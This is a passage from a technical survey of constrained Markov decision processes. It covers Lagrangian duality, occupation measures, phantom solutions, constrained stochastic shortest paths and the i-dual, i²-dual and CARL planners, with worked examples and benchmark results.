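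For the machine there is one price, λ. Including the charge for failures, "always fast" costs 1 + 0.2λ and "always careful" costs 4 + 0.04λ. No policy does better than the cheaper of the two, so the lower bound is

min(1 + 0.2λ, 4 + 0.04λ) − 0.10λ.

The bound is the smaller of 1 + 0.1λ, from "always fast", and 4 − 0.06λ, from "always careful". It rises with λ until the two lines cross, where 0.16λ = 3 and so λ = 18.75, and then falls. Its maximum is 2.875, which equals the optimal number of steps, so there is no gap.

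The dual variable for the failure limit, 18.75, is the rate at which expected steps per episode fall as the permitted probability of failure rises. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would save 0.01 × 18.75, or about 0.19 steps per episode. The same rate applies to any limit between 0.04 and 0.20. No policy can meet a limit below 0.04, and above 0.20 the dual variable is zero because "always fast" already meets the limit.

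Knowing the right multiplier λ isn't enough to find the optimal policy. At λ = 18.75, both ways of working cost 4.75 with the failure penalty included, so every policy ties, including "always fast", which violates the limit. At a smaller λ only "always fast" is optimal, and at a larger λ only "always careful". No λ makes the policy that fails with probability 0.10 the only optimal one, so the controller has to use the limit itself to find the right mixture, as the linear program over expected visits does.

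In a general model, the dual is also a linear program. It has a value v(x) for each live state, which bounds the remaining cost from x with the charges included:

- maximise Σ η(x) v(x) − Σ λ_j d_j
- subject to v(x) ≤ c_0(x,a) + Σ λ_j c_j(x,a) + Σ q(y|x,a) v(y) for all x and a,
- and λ_j ≥ 0 for all j.

For the machine, v(s) = 4.75 and the objective is 4.75 − 1.875 = 2.875.

With finitely many states and actions, the standard duality theorem for linear programs rules out a duality gap if every policy ends the episode from every live state and some policy meets the limits. Infinite models need further conditions, and Altman proves that suitable ones rule out a gap for transient models with countably many states and for models with a uniform Lyapunov function. Unlike earlier methods, his method of approximating constrained models by finite ones doesn't rely on a Slater condition, which requires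 some policy to meet every limit with room to spare.

Altman's results are for countable state spaces. Chu (2015), in *Some contributions to Markov decision processes*, applies the convex analytic approach to constrained absorbing models with more general state spaces and costs that may be unbounded above and below.

### How much a policy has to randomise

With one limit, the policy for the machine had to randomise between two actions in one state. A finite model with one limit never needs more randomisation than this, however many states it has.

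The linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set, and a corner has at most as many positive unknowns as the program has rows. If we leave out the live states that this solution doesn't visit, and n remain, the program has n flow equations and J limits, so at most n + J of the ρ(x,a) are positive. Each remaining state is visited, so it has at least one positive ρ(x,a). That leaves at most J others, so the corresponding optimal stationary policy uses at most J more actions than a deterministic one.

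Similarly, for mixed policies, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies is enough to reach the optimum under J limits. Each policy corresponds to a point whose J + 1 coordinates are its main cost and its constrained costs. In a finite model where every policy ends, the deterministic stationary policies give finitely many points, and the points of all other policies lie in their convex hull. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a convex hull in J + 1 dimensions is a weighted average of at most J + 2 of the points that generate it. An optimal policy lies on the boundary of the hull, where J + 1 points are enough. For the machine, the hull is the line segment from (1, 0.20) to (4, 0.04), and the optimum is at (2.875, 0.10).

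An occupation measure is extreme if it isn't a weighted average of two different ones. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove, for very general state and action spaces, that a finite occupation measure is extreme among the finite ones exactly when some deterministic stationary policy generates it. The theorem needs no continuity or compactness assumptions.

To conclude that an optimal mixture of J + 1 deterministic stationary policies exists, they do need further assumptions:

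- The action space is compact, transitions are continuous, and costs are non-negative and lower semicontinuous (they may jump down at a limit but not up).
- Some policy meets the limits at a finite main cost.
- Any policy with an infinite expected episode length makes at least one of the costs infinite.

They credit Feinberg and Rothblum with the earlier result for absorbing models.

A controller may also want to convert an optimal stationary policy into a mixed one. Denardo and colleagues call this "splitting" and give a formula for doing it one state at a time. Take a stationary policy σ that randomises in state y. For each action a that it uses there, let n_a be the expected number of visits to y if the controller always takes a in y and follows σ everywhere else. The occupation measure of σ is the average of the occupation measures of these modified policies, with weights

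γ(a) = ρ(y,a)/n_a.

The weights add up to 1. Let h be the probability of ever reaching y, and let r_a be the probability of returning to y after taking a there, so n_a = h/(1 − r_a). Under σ, the probability of returning is r, the average of the r_a weighted by σ(a|y), so ρ(y) = h/(1 − r). Each weight is therefore σ(a|y)(1 − r_a)/(1 − r), and the sum over a is (1 − r)/(1 − r) = 1. For the machine, the weights are 0.375/1 = 0.375 for "always fast" and 2.5/4 = 0.625 for "always careful", as before.

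If σ randomises in several states, Denardo and colleagues peel off one deterministic policy at a time:

1. Start with a deterministic policy that uses only actions that σ uses.
2. Subtract the largest multiple of its occupation measure that leaves no negative entries. This multiple is the policy's weight in the mixture.
3. The subtraction uses up at least one action in some state. Switch to one of the remaining actions there and repeat.

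Consecutive policies differ in exactly one state. When a step uses up actions in several states at once, the algorithm keeps this pattern by inserting policies with weight zero. Denardo and colleagues give an example with two states that the process never leaves, each of which is the starting state with probability 1/2. If, in each state, σ chooses between two actions with equal probability, a chain of three policies connects two that differ in both states, but the middle one must have weight zero.

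Their formula and algorithm apply to discounted models with finitely many states and actions. Feinberg and Rothblum, in *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012), give an efficient algorithm for finite absorbing models in general. They solve a constrained problem by finding an optimal stationary policy and then splitting it. Assigning a weight to every deterministic policy instead would be impractical for most models, since 30 states with two actions each already give over a billion such policies. Altman gives another linear program for finding optimal mixtures.

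### Solutions that no policy generates

A policy's expected visits solve the flow equation, but a solution may include visits that do not occur under any policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau call such a solution a phantom solution and show that one can occur even in an absorbing model.

The example has only one action. The process starts in state 1 or state 2, each with probability 1/2. From state 1 it moves to the absorbing state 0. From any state i ≥ 2 it moves to state 1 with probability 1 − β and to i + 1 with probability β, for some fixed β between 0 and 1. The expected number of visits is 1 for state 1 and ½βⁱ⁻² for each i ≥ 2, and the sum of these is finite.

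The model also contains two states, −1 and −2, that no other state leads to. In each of them, the process would stay put with probability 1 − β and move to the other with probability β. It never starts in either, so the true number of visits is zero. But the flow equation for state −1 is

ρ(−1) = (1 − β)ρ(−1) + βρ(−2),

and the one for −2 is the same with the two states exchanged. Both hold whenever ρ(−1) = ρ(−2) = K, for any K ≥ 0. If K is positive, the solution describes visits that circulate between the two states without ever having entered them.

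Such a solution can invalidate the linear program if some costs are negative. For example, if each step in state −1 has a main cost of −1, increasing K lowers the objective without bound, although no policy ever collects this reward. Similarly, an unreachable cycle through a charging station could satisfy a constraint that requires at least five expected visits to one, without the policy actually making those visits. If all costs are non-negative, unreachable cycles are harmless because they can only add to the costs, and removing them leaves a genuine occupation measure.

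Removing them is always possible in an absorbing model. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that every solution of the flow equation is the sum of two parts: the occupation measure of some stationary policy σ, and a measure that σ's transitions leave unchanged. The second part is a circulation that needs no starts and never drains into the absorbing state. They then prove that the following statements are equivalent:

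- The only circulation is zero.
- There are no phantom solutions.
- The set of all solutions is bounded.

If zero is the only circulation, every solution is an occupation measure by the decomposition. The total mass of an occupation measure is E[T], which has a common bound over all policies in an absorbing model, so the set of solutions is bounded. If there is a non-zero circulation, adding any positive multiple of it to a solution gives another solution, so the set is unbounded.

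In a finite model, this gives a test that maximises the total number of visits subject only to the flow equation and ρ ≥ 0. The maximum is finite exactly when no policy can keep the episode going forever from any live state, including states that the process can't reach. The deletion procedure from the previous section checks the same thing. If the model is absorbing for its given start but fails the test, deleting the unreachable states removes all phantoms. If a cycle remained among the other states, some policy could reach it and never leave, so the model would not be absorbing.

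"Unreachable" is harder to define with uncountably many states, because the process may have probability zero of hitting any particular state. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau handle this with a reference distribution λ. They assume that the action sets are compact and that the probability of moving into any given set of states is continuous in the action. They then define λ as the distribution of the state after a geometrically distributed number of steps, under a policy that gives positive probability to each action in a countable dense set. This distribution gives positive probability to every set of states that some policy can reach with positive probability.

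Their extra condition requires a solution to assign zero visits to every set of live states that has probability zero under λ. In an absorbing model, a solution of the flow equation is an occupation measure if and only if it meets this condition. In the example, λ gives probability zero to states −1 and −2, so K must be 0.

Discounted models don't have this problem. With a discount factor γ below 1, the flow equation multiplies all arrivals by γ. A circulation's total mass would then be at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

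### When limits of policies are still policies

Even without phantoms, the program may have no optimal solution, as in the earlier examples with infinitely many states. If the set of occupation measures is compact, an optimal solution exists whenever the costs are bounded and continuous in the action and some policy meets the cost limits. Compactness ensures that the occupation measures of a sequence of ever better policies have a limit point that is itself an occupation measure.

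In a finite model where every policy ends, the set of expected visits is compact because the solutions of the flow equation form a bounded polytope. For absorbing models in general, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that compactness is equivalent to uniform absorption under the same continuity and compactness conditions as above. Convergence here requires the expected total to converge for every bounded cost that is continuous in the action.

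One half of the proof uses the uniform bound on the time left before absorption. For any ε > 0 there is a step k after which the expected number of steps left is less than ε under every policy, so only the distributions of the state and action over the first k steps matter, up to an error of ε. Since the action sets are compact and the transitions are continuous, varying the policy can't move the probability in these distributions to ever more remote states.

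Without uniform absorption, expected visits can disappear in the limit. In the earlier model with "stay" and "advance", a policy that advances n times and then stays makes 2 expected visits to state n + 1, for every n. As n grows, the expected number of visits to each state tends to its value under "always advance", but those 2 visits occur at ever more distant states and do not appear in the limit. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau use a closely related model to illustrate the loss of compactness.

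A similar loss can cause a duality gap. In the earlier model with a limit action, each action n has an expected time of 2 and leads into a path with probability 1/n, while the limit action takes just one step. If the controller must maximize the expected time while keeping the probability of entering a path at 0, only the limit action is allowed, so the best expected time is 1. If the constraint is replaced with a penalty λ for entering a path, action n has value 2 − λ/n, which approaches 2 as n grows, however large λ is. The dual bound is therefore 2, so the duality gap is one step.

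Convex duality would rule out this gap if some policy stayed strictly below the limit, but the limit is a probability of 0, so no policy can. Compactness would rule it out if the model were uniformly absorbing. The example also depends on a negative cost, since each step costs −1. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the limits, provided that costs are non-negative and lower semicontinuous, the action space is compact and transitions are continuous. Their proof doesn't require the model to be absorbing.

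## Requiring only that the goal can be reached: constrained stochastic shortest paths

A drone that can hover indefinitely violates the assumption that every policy ends the episode. Planning researchers therefore relax this assumption by allowing policies that never finish, but they give those policies a cost so high that no optimal controller would choose them.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis set out the usual assumptions in 1991. They call a stationary policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. Their two main conditions are:

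- Reachability: at least one stationary policy is proper.
- Infinite cost: every improper stationary policy has an infinite expected total cost from at least one starting state.

In a road network without randomness, this means that every town has a route to the destination and every cycle has positive length. Eaton and Zadeh already used proper policies, but they required a positive cost at every step. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow negative costs, as long as improper policies still have infinite total cost. For the machine, "the goal" includes both absorbing states, so an episode that ends in failure counts as finished.

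### Checking the two conditions

With finitely many states, reachability requires only a chain of possible transitions from each live state to the goal. The controller can then choose, in each state, an action that may bring the process one step closer to the goal. As in the proof for transient models, such a policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

The simplest way to guarantee infinite cost is to make every step cost at least some c > 0. The expected total cost is then at least c·E[T], which is infinite if the episode may never end. Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum (2017) use strictly positive costs in *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning* and assume that the controller can always reach the goal.

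Free steps are harmless if the controller can't repeat them forever without incurring a cost. When no cost is negative, we can check this by applying the deletion procedure for transient models to the free actions only. An improper stationary policy may enter a set of live states that it never leaves, and its cost then stays finite only if every action it takes in the states it visits infinitely often is free. The infinite-cost condition therefore holds exactly when the procedure deletes every live state. For the machine with "fast" and "wait", the procedure deletes s if waiting costs 1 and keeps s if waiting is free.

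### Why this is enough without limits

Without limits on other costs, the least expected cost v(x) from each live state x should satisfy Bellman's equation,

v(x) = min over a of [c(x,a) + Σ q(y|x,a) v(y)],

where the sum runs over live states. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that under their assumptions the optimal cost is the only solution, and that some optimal policy is deterministic, stationary and proper. They also prove that value iteration, which applies the right-hand side again and again, converges to the optimal cost from any starting guess.

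The proof depends on a test for properness. Suppose that v is finite and that a deterministic stationary policy μ satisfies

v(x) ≥ c(x,μ(x)) + Σ q(y|x,μ(x)) v(y)

in every live state. Applying the inequality t times shows that v(x) is at least the expected cost of the first t steps plus the expected value of v at step t. That last term is bounded because there are finitely many states, so the expected cost of the first t steps can't grow without limit. But an improper policy has infinite cost from some state. Hence μ is proper.

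This keeps policy iteration among the proper policies. The algorithm starts with a proper policy, computes its cost v, and then in each state chooses the action that minimises the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. The new policy passes the test, so it is proper too, and it costs no more than the old one. If there are finitely many actions, the improvements eventually stop, and v then solves the equation.

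The test also shows that there is only one solution. Let v and v′ be two solutions, and let μ′ choose the minimising actions for v′. Then μ′ is proper and has cost v′. For any action, v is at most the cost of that step plus the expected value of v at the next state. Applying this inequality at each step of μ′ until the goal is reached gives v ≤ v′. Swapping the two solutions gives v′ ≤ v, so v = v′.

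When every policy is proper, each round of value iteration shrinks the error by a fixed factor in a suitable norm. This geometric rate is not guaranteed in general once improper policies are allowed, so convergence may be slower. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one live state, where staying costs 1 and finishing costs 2, so each round replaces v by min(1 + v, 2). The guesses 0 and 0.5 become 1 and 1.5, which are just as far apart, though value iteration still reaches the correct answer, 2.

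If staying had zero cost, the update would be min(v, 2), and every number up to 2 would solve the equation. Bertsekas and Yu use this kind of example to show how the standard algorithms fail. Value iteration stops immediately at any initial guess up to 2, and policy iteration may stop at the policy that finishes at cost 2, although staying forever has a total cost of 0.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact, transitions are continuous in the action, and costs are lower semicontinuous. Bertsekas and Yu recall the "blackmailer's problem" to show what can go wrong without such conditions. At each step the blackmailer demands an amount u, greater than 0 and at most 1, and the episode ends with probability u². Demanding the same u every time earns u/u² = 1/u on average. Every stationary policy is proper, but none is optimal because a smaller demand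 always earns more.

With infinitely many states, a policy can reach the goal with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected number of steps. In *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas (2017) therefore requires that number to be finite for a policy to count as proper.

### Approximate values can create endless loops

The properness test assumes that the controller knows v exactly. In large problems it often has only an estimate, and choosing the action that looks best under that estimate can produce an improper policy. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) works out how large the error may be when every step costs 1 and the aim is to finish as soon as possible.

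Suppose the estimate is within ε of the true optimal value everywhere. The error can make the chosen action look up to ε better than it is and the best action up to ε worse, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The best action lowers the expected remaining time by 1 per step, so the chosen action lowers it by at least 1 − 2ε. If ε < 1/2, the episode therefore takes at most v(x)/(1 − 2ε) steps on average.

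The threshold of one half can't be raised. Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal and can either advance or stand still. The true remaining times are 2 at its current position and 1 at the next. If the estimate is 1.5 at both positions, both estimates are off by exactly one half and the two actions look equally good, so the robot may stand still forever.

### Adding limits

A constrained stochastic shortest path problem (CSSP) has finitely many states and actions, a starting state and a set of goal states. Each action has a primary cost and one or more secondary costs. The controller minimises the expected primary cost of reaching the goal while keeping each expected secondary cost within its limit. Schmalz and Trevizan assume that a proper policy exists from each state and that every improper policy has an infinite primary cost. They require every action's primary cost to be strictly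 positive but allow secondary costs to be zero.

The primary cost has to rule out endless loops, because a secondary cost may be zero on a loop. Waiting, for example, adds nothing to the probability of failure. Suppose the machine can only work fast or wait, and must minimise its expected number of steps with a failure probability of at most 0.10. Any policy that is certain to finish must eventually work fast, so it fails with probability 0.20. To meet the limit, the machine has to leave the job unfinished with probability at least one half.

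If waiting is free, the optimal policy waits forever, at no cost and with no failures. If waiting costs 1 per step, every policy within the limit has an infinite primary cost. The linear program then has no solution, because the flow equation forces ρ_fast = 1, which shows that the machine can't do the job within the limit. Reachability guarantees that a proper policy exists, but the example shows that there may be none that meets the limits.

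The Lagrangian method needs the same assumption. With multipliers λ_j ≥ 0, a step costs c_0 + Σ λ_j c_j, which is at least c_0 when the secondary costs are non-negative. An improper policy therefore still has infinite cost, whatever the multipliers are. If only battery use made hovering costly, setting the battery multiplier to zero would reduce the cost of hovering to zero again.

The linear program over expected visits still works, even though some policies never reach the goal. If each step has a primary cost of at least c > 0, a policy π with primary cost C_0(π) takes at most C_0(π)/c steps on average. If C_0(π) is finite, some stationary policy has the same expected visits as π. The program can also have solutions that don't match the expected visits of any policy, but these are harmless because no cost is negative.

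### Randomised and deterministic policies

Schmalz and Trevizan illustrate the need for randomisation with a commuter who wants to get to work as quickly as possible, with an expected price of at most 15 and an expected effort of at most 10. The commuter can run, take a taxi, or walk to a station where half of the trains are cancelled. The only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin between running and the taxi, which takes one unit of time and meets both limits exactly. Always running would break one limit, and always taking the taxi would break the other.

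Both optimal multipliers in this example are zero. Looser limits would not save any time, because running and the taxi are equally fast and nothing is faster. But a commuter who ignored the limits because the multipliers are zero might run every day and exceed the limit on effort.

Randomisation makes value functions harder to use. Each cost needs its own value function V_j, and all of them must belong to the same policy π:

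V_j(x) = Σ π(a|x) [c_j(x,a) + Σ q(y|x,a) V_j(y)].

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over live states. The equation is bilinear because it multiplies two unknowns, π(a|x) and V_j(y). Without limits, the controller can take the best action in each state, and π drops out.

As we saw with the machine's coin policies, costs aren't linear in a policy's action probabilities, so the solutions of these equations don't form a convex set. Trevizan and colleagues describe the resulting non-convex problem as intractable for all but the smallest cases. The program over expected visits, however, is linear and can be solved in polynomial time.

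Trevizan and colleagues mention two reasons one may still want a deterministic policy: people may find it easier to understand and trust, and agents that randomise independently may fail to coordinate. But finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-complete, a result they attribute to a 2000 paper by Feinberg on constrained discounted models.

Finding the best deterministic policy is hard even in a simple case. A courier drives through a fixed series of towns, can pay a toll in each to save some time, and has a limited budget for tolls. A deterministic policy has to choose which tolls to pay, which is the NP-hard knapsack problem. A courier who may randomise can pay the tolls that save the most time per coin, then spend the rest of the budget by paying one more toll with some probability.

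Dolgov and Durfee studied deterministic policies for constrained models in 2005, including models with a different discount factor for each cost. Trevizan and colleagues note that their algorithm, i-dual, could also find deterministic policies if a mixed-integer program replaced its linear program.

For the machine with "fast" and "careful", requiring a deterministic stationary policy raises the expected number of steps from 2.875 to 4, because "always careful" is the only such policy within the failure limit of 0.10. Letting the policy count steps removes most of this increase. If the machine works carefully for four steps and then fast, it fails with probability 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.091, and takes about 3.05 steps on average.

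### I-dual: growing the linear program

The full linear program includes every state that the controller could reach, even if an optimal policy visits only a few. In 2016 Trevizan and colleagues introduced i-dual, which they believed to be the first heuristic search algorithm for CSSPs. Its name comes from "the dual", planning researchers' term for the program over expected visits.

I-dual needs a heuristic for each cost, which estimates the expected cost still to come from a state. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the least possible cost. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

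1. Start with a partial problem that contains only the starting state. This state is on the fringe, which means that i-dual has not yet examined its actions.
2. Expand the fringe states that the current policy can reach, by adding their actions and all the states to which those actions may lead. New states that aren't goals join the fringe.
3. Treat every fringe state as an artificial goal. Entering it ends the partial problem and incurs its heuristic estimate of each cost, once.
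4. Solve the linear program for the partial problem. The limits apply to the costs incurred so far plus the estimates.
5. If the solution sends flow into any fringe state, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and read off the policy.

For example, suppose a drone can fly to either A or B in one minute. The heuristic estimates the remaining time as 3 minutes from A and 8 from B, so the program sends all the flow to A. I-dual expands A and the states behind it, and finds that the rest of the route actually takes 5 minutes. The total is 6 minutes, and the route through B would take at least 9, so the algorithm stops without expanding B. If the route through A had needed too much fuel, the program would have diverted some or all of the flow to B, and i-dual would have expanded B next.

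The final policy is optimal if the heuristics are admissible, meaning that they never overestimate. The partial problem's cost is then a lower bound on the true optimum. Once the policy no longer enters the fringe, its costs involve no estimates, so its true cost equals that lower bound.

Inadmissible heuristics can be faster, but an overestimate of the primary cost may lead to a suboptimal policy. If a heuristic overestimates a secondary cost, a permissible policy may seem to exceed the limit on that cost, and i-dual may then find no solution even though one exists. Any policy i-dual returns still meets the limits, because the final costs contain no estimates.

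Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full linear program on three sets of problems. In search and rescue, a vehicle has to find a survivor quickly on limited fuel. In the elevator problems, each passenger has separate limits on expected waiting time and expected travel time. In the "exploding blocks" problems, the controller rearranges blocks that may explode, with a limit on the expected number of explosions. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per instance. The table shows how many of 30 runs finished and their average time, with i-dual using its best admissible heuristic.

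| Problem | Full linear program | I-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 5 × 5 grid, 25% of locations uncertain, survivor at distance 3 | 30 (121 s) | 30 (1.4 s) |
| The same with 50% of locations uncertain | 0 | 30 (30 s) |
| Exploding blocks, first problem, 5 blocks | 30 (849 s) | 30 (10 s) |
| One elevator, four people waiting, two still to come | 30 (138 s) | 11 (736 s) |
| Two elevators, two people waiting, one still to come | 30 (375 s) | 16 (754 s) |

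I-dual had the largest advantage over solving the full program where an optimal policy needs only a small part of the state space. In the first blocks problem it explored about 3,500 states, compared with 343,000 for the full program. The one-elevator problems had fewer than 40,000 reachable states, so solving the full program took little computation. With two elevators, the admissible heuristics either were slow to compute or gave poor guidance. With an inadmissible heuristic, i-dual solved many two-elevator problems and some three-elevator problems, but without a guarantee of optimality.

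### I²-dual: estimates that respect probabilities and limits

The heuristics in these experiments ignored probabilities and treated each action as if the controller could choose its outcome, which turns the task into an ordinary planning problem. For the machine, one careful step would then be enough to reach the goal, so the heuristic would estimate the remaining time as 1 step and the risk of failure as 0.01, although every policy fails with probability at least 0.04. The heuristics also treated each cost separately, so an estimate of fuel use could assume a route too slow for the time limit.

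Trevizan and colleagues addressed both problems in 2017 with heuristics based on expected visits. They describe a state by several variables, such as a vehicle's position and whether a survivor is on board. For each variable, they write a small flow problem that tracks only its values. Additional equations require each action to have the same expected number of uses in every flow problem. The limits on secondary costs can also be included because they are linear in the expected visits.

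The expected visits of any real policy satisfy all these equations. The small problems may also allow solutions that no real policy could achieve, so their minimum cost is a lower bound and the heuristic is admissible.

Their new planner, i²-dual, puts these flow problems into the same linear program that updates the policy. Flow that reaches the fringe enters the small problems, which estimate the cost of getting from there to the goal. The limits apply to the total of the costs before the fringe and the estimated costs after it, so a policy that uses most of its fuel before the fringe has only the remainder for the rest of the way. A separate heuristic can't easily account for this, because the amount already used depends on the policy, which the program is still choosing. The program also needs only one copy of the small problems for the whole fringe.

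Trevizan and colleagues tested i²-dual on search and rescue and on a printer with unreliable components, where one constraint limited the expected number of paper jams. On 13 printer problems, i²-dual solved between 30% and 100% of the instances, while no version of i-dual solved any. It was also up to 34 times as fast as the next best planner in that domain. In search and rescue, i²-dual solved at least as many instances as every version of i-dual, but where it tied with the best version, the running times did not differ significantly.

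### CARL: searching over prices

Schmalz and Trevizan returned to value functions with CARL, which avoids the bilinear equations by fixing the prices first. For given prices, the problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem with a single cost, and planners already have fast algorithms for those. The search over prices then works as follows:

1. Set every price to zero and find an optimal deterministic policy for the combined cost. The solver also records how much of each separate cost the policy incurs.
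2. Compare each secondary cost with its limit. The difference C_j − d_j is the slope of the Lagrangian lower bound in the direction of price λ_j (a subgradient where the bound has a kink). CARL changes one price at a time to raise the bound, and starts each new shortest path problem from the values found for the previous one.
3. Once the bound stops rising, find all the actions that tie for best at those prices, not just one optimal policy.
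4. Solve a small linear system for the expected visits to these actions. The solution must respect every limit, use up exactly those limits with a positive price, and have a primary cost equal to the bound. The policy follows from the proportions of visits, as before.

For the machine, a failure penalty of λ = 0 gives "always fast" and the line 1 + 0.1λ. A high penalty, such as λ = 50, gives "always careful" and the line 4 − 0.06λ. CARL next tries λ = 18.75, where the two lines cross. No policy does better there than these two, so the search ends. The two actions tie at this penalty, and solving the linear system gives 0.375 fast steps and 2.5 careful ones.

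Changing one Lagrange multiplier at a time can get stuck. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with three actions, each leading straight to the goal, and two secondary costs with limits of 1. One action has primary cost 10 and meets both limits. Each of the others has primary cost 1 but incurs 11 of one secondary cost and none of the other. With both multipliers at zero, the lower bound is 1. Raising either multiplier alone lowers the bound, because the controller switches to the action that avoids the corresponding cost. Raising both to 2 lifts the bound to 10, which is the optimum. CARL detects such failures because the primary cost of the extracted policy exceeds the bound, and it then switches to a slower method that changes all multipliers together and is certain to converge.

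An earlier algorithm by Hong and Williams also searches over Lagrange multipliers, but it looks for the best deterministic policy. Finding the best multipliers is not enough for that, because the lower bound they give may be below the cost of every deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints. The algorithm therefore needs a further, computationally demanding stage that enumerates deterministic policies. Schmalz and Trevizan report that CARL finds the multipliers about twice as fast on average as Hong and Williams's algorithm.

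CARL was tested on 43 problems, with 30 instances each, from five domains: search and rescue, elevators, exploding blocks, the printer, and a car journey with flat tyres. It solved 1,264 of the 1,290 instances within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, whereas the earlier methods, i-dual and i²-dual, solved 808. On problems where every method solved all instances, CARL was on average ten times as fast as the best of the other methods. All 26 unsolved instances were elevator problems. I-dual did better than CARL on problems with one elevator, partly because these were the only benchmarks where changing one Lagrange multiplier at a time failed.

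I²-dual was faster on the printer problems with the tightest limits on failure. In one version that allowed at most 0.2 expected component failures, i²-dual took 65 seconds on average and CARL took 235 with its fastest admissible heuristic. CARL's heuristics ignore the limits, so they give little guidance when few policies satisfy them. With looser limits CARL was faster, and on several problems it solved all 30 instances while the older planners solved none.

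CARL's speed also depends on few limits affecting the solution. Over the solved instances, it needed an average of 6.7 shortest path problems and never more than 30. At the end, an average of 0.62 Lagrange multipliers were positive, and never more than two. In nearly all the flat-tyre problems, every multiplier was zero. Schmalz and Trevizan took the benchmarks from earlier work and didn't select them to suit CARL, but the results are weak evidence about problems in which many limits matter at once. They expect that changing one multiplier at a time may scale poorly with the number of limits.

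## Allowing policies that never end

The assumptions so far either rule out endless episodes or give them infinite cost. Neither assumption suits a robot that can stand at its charger at zero cost, or a landlord who may decide never to sell. Several authors therefore assume nothing about whether episodes end and put conditions on the costs instead. The expected number of visits to a state may then be infinite, but the expected total costs can still be finite because infinitely many visits at zero cost add up to zero.

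### Non-negative costs

The simplest case has non-negative costs. For this case, Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy also assume a semicontinuous model (compact actions, continuous transitions and lower semicontinuous costs, as in every finite model) and at least one solution of the linear program with finite cost. Under these assumptions, some randomised stationary policy generates an optimal solution of the linear program, and that policy is optimal among all policies.

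Piunovskiy and Zhang show that an optimal policy exists by looking at the probability distribution that each policy gives over whole histories. These distributions form a compact set, so a sequence of ever better policies has a limit point that is itself a policy. The expected cost of the first n steps can't jump up in the limit. With non-negative costs, the full total is the supremum of these n-step totals, so it can't jump up either. The limit policy therefore costs no more than the policies that approach it.

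Rewards behave differently. If the machine waits n steps and then works fast, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 for every n. But as n grows, these policies approach "always wait", which never reaches the goal.

The proof of the other half of the result, that a stationary policy is enough, has to deal with infinite visits directly. Guo and Zhang (2018) give the construction in *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes*, which extends the theorem to continuous time. One of their motivations is epidemics, where the aim is to minimise the total time for which a disease is endemic, and discounting has no obvious monetary meaning. Their construction separates out the states from which the controller can keep every cost at zero forever, which we call free states.

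In a finite model, a policy with finite costs can visit only free states infinitely often. Let v(x) be the least expected total from x of all J + 1 costs added together. If x isn't free, v(x) is positive, and for some number m the next m steps from x cost at least v(x)/2 on average, whatever the controller does. Now take a policy whose costs add up to K, and sum the expected cost of the m steps that begin at each visit to x. No step counts more than m times, so this sum is at most mK. Hence

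expected visits to x ≤ 2mK/v(x).

Outside the free states, the controller can therefore use a stationary policy that chooses each action in the same proportion of visits as the old policy did, as in an absorbing model. Inside them, it takes actions that cost nothing and never lead out. The new policy visits each non-free state at most as often as the old one did, and may visit some less often because the old policy could leave the free states after entering them. So none of the J + 1 costs increases.

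The free states thus act as a goal, without the modeller having to declare one. Piunovskiy and Zhang note that one can merge them into a single costless absorbing state after restricting the actions available there.

### Making endless policies expensive

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* assumes that every cost is strictly positive except in absorbing states. It studies routing with several additive costs and needs no assumption about which states the process can keep returning to. In a finite model with such costs, policies that never end are ruled out because their total cost is infinite, as in shortest path problems.

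In *Decision Processes with Total-Cost Criteria*, Demko and Hill (1981) study unconstrained problems with arbitrary state spaces and arbitrary sets of discrete distributions as actions. They show that if costs are non-negative, some Markov strategy is nearly optimal from every starting state at once. If costs are strictly positive and depend only on the current state, some stationary strategy is too.

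Requiring strictly positive costs does not suit a limit on the probability of failure, because a step without risk has zero failure cost. Piunovskiy and Zhang's theorem on optimal mixtures assumes only that every policy with infinite expected visits makes some total cost infinite, though not necessarily the same one for each policy. For example, hovering forever might make a drone's total battery use infinite, while circling forever might make its total mission time infinite.

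Ruling out endless policies in this way doesn't make the model absorbing. In a stopping problem, the policy "stop at step n" has a finite expected length for each n, but these lengths have no common upper bound. Results that require such a bound don't apply, which is one reason Piunovskiy and Zhang needed new proofs. Their theorem does cover stopping problems in which at least one cost stays above a fixed positive amount on every step before stopping.

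### Costs of either sign

Dufour and Piunovskiy drop non-negativity. With finitely many actions, they make two assumptions:

- A single probability distribution on the states gives positive weight to every set that some transition can hit with positive probability. With countably many states, this always holds.
- For each cost taken alone, the linear program without any limits has a finite value.

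If the constrained program has an optimal solution, some stationary policy is optimal and achieves the program's value. Unlike the theorem for non-negative costs, this one assumes that such a solution exists.

The proof turns a solution ρ into a policy σ even where ρ is infinite. For countably many states, it works as follows. If ρ assigns infinitely many visits to an action in a state, σ always takes that action there (or one of them, if there are several). In all other visited states, σ chooses actions in proportion to their visits under ρ, as usual. The expected visits under σ are the smallest solution of its flow equation and are no larger than ρ. This comparison can't fail at a state that receives arrivals from an infinitely repeated action, because ρ already assigns that state infinitely many visits.

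Subtracting the visits under σ from ρ leaves an excess. Adding copies of this excess to ρ gives more solutions of the flow equation. If the excess had a negative total for some cost, adding more and more copies would push the value of the program for that cost to −∞, which the second assumption rules out. So its total is nonnegative for every cost, and σ does at least as well as ρ on the objective and on every limit.

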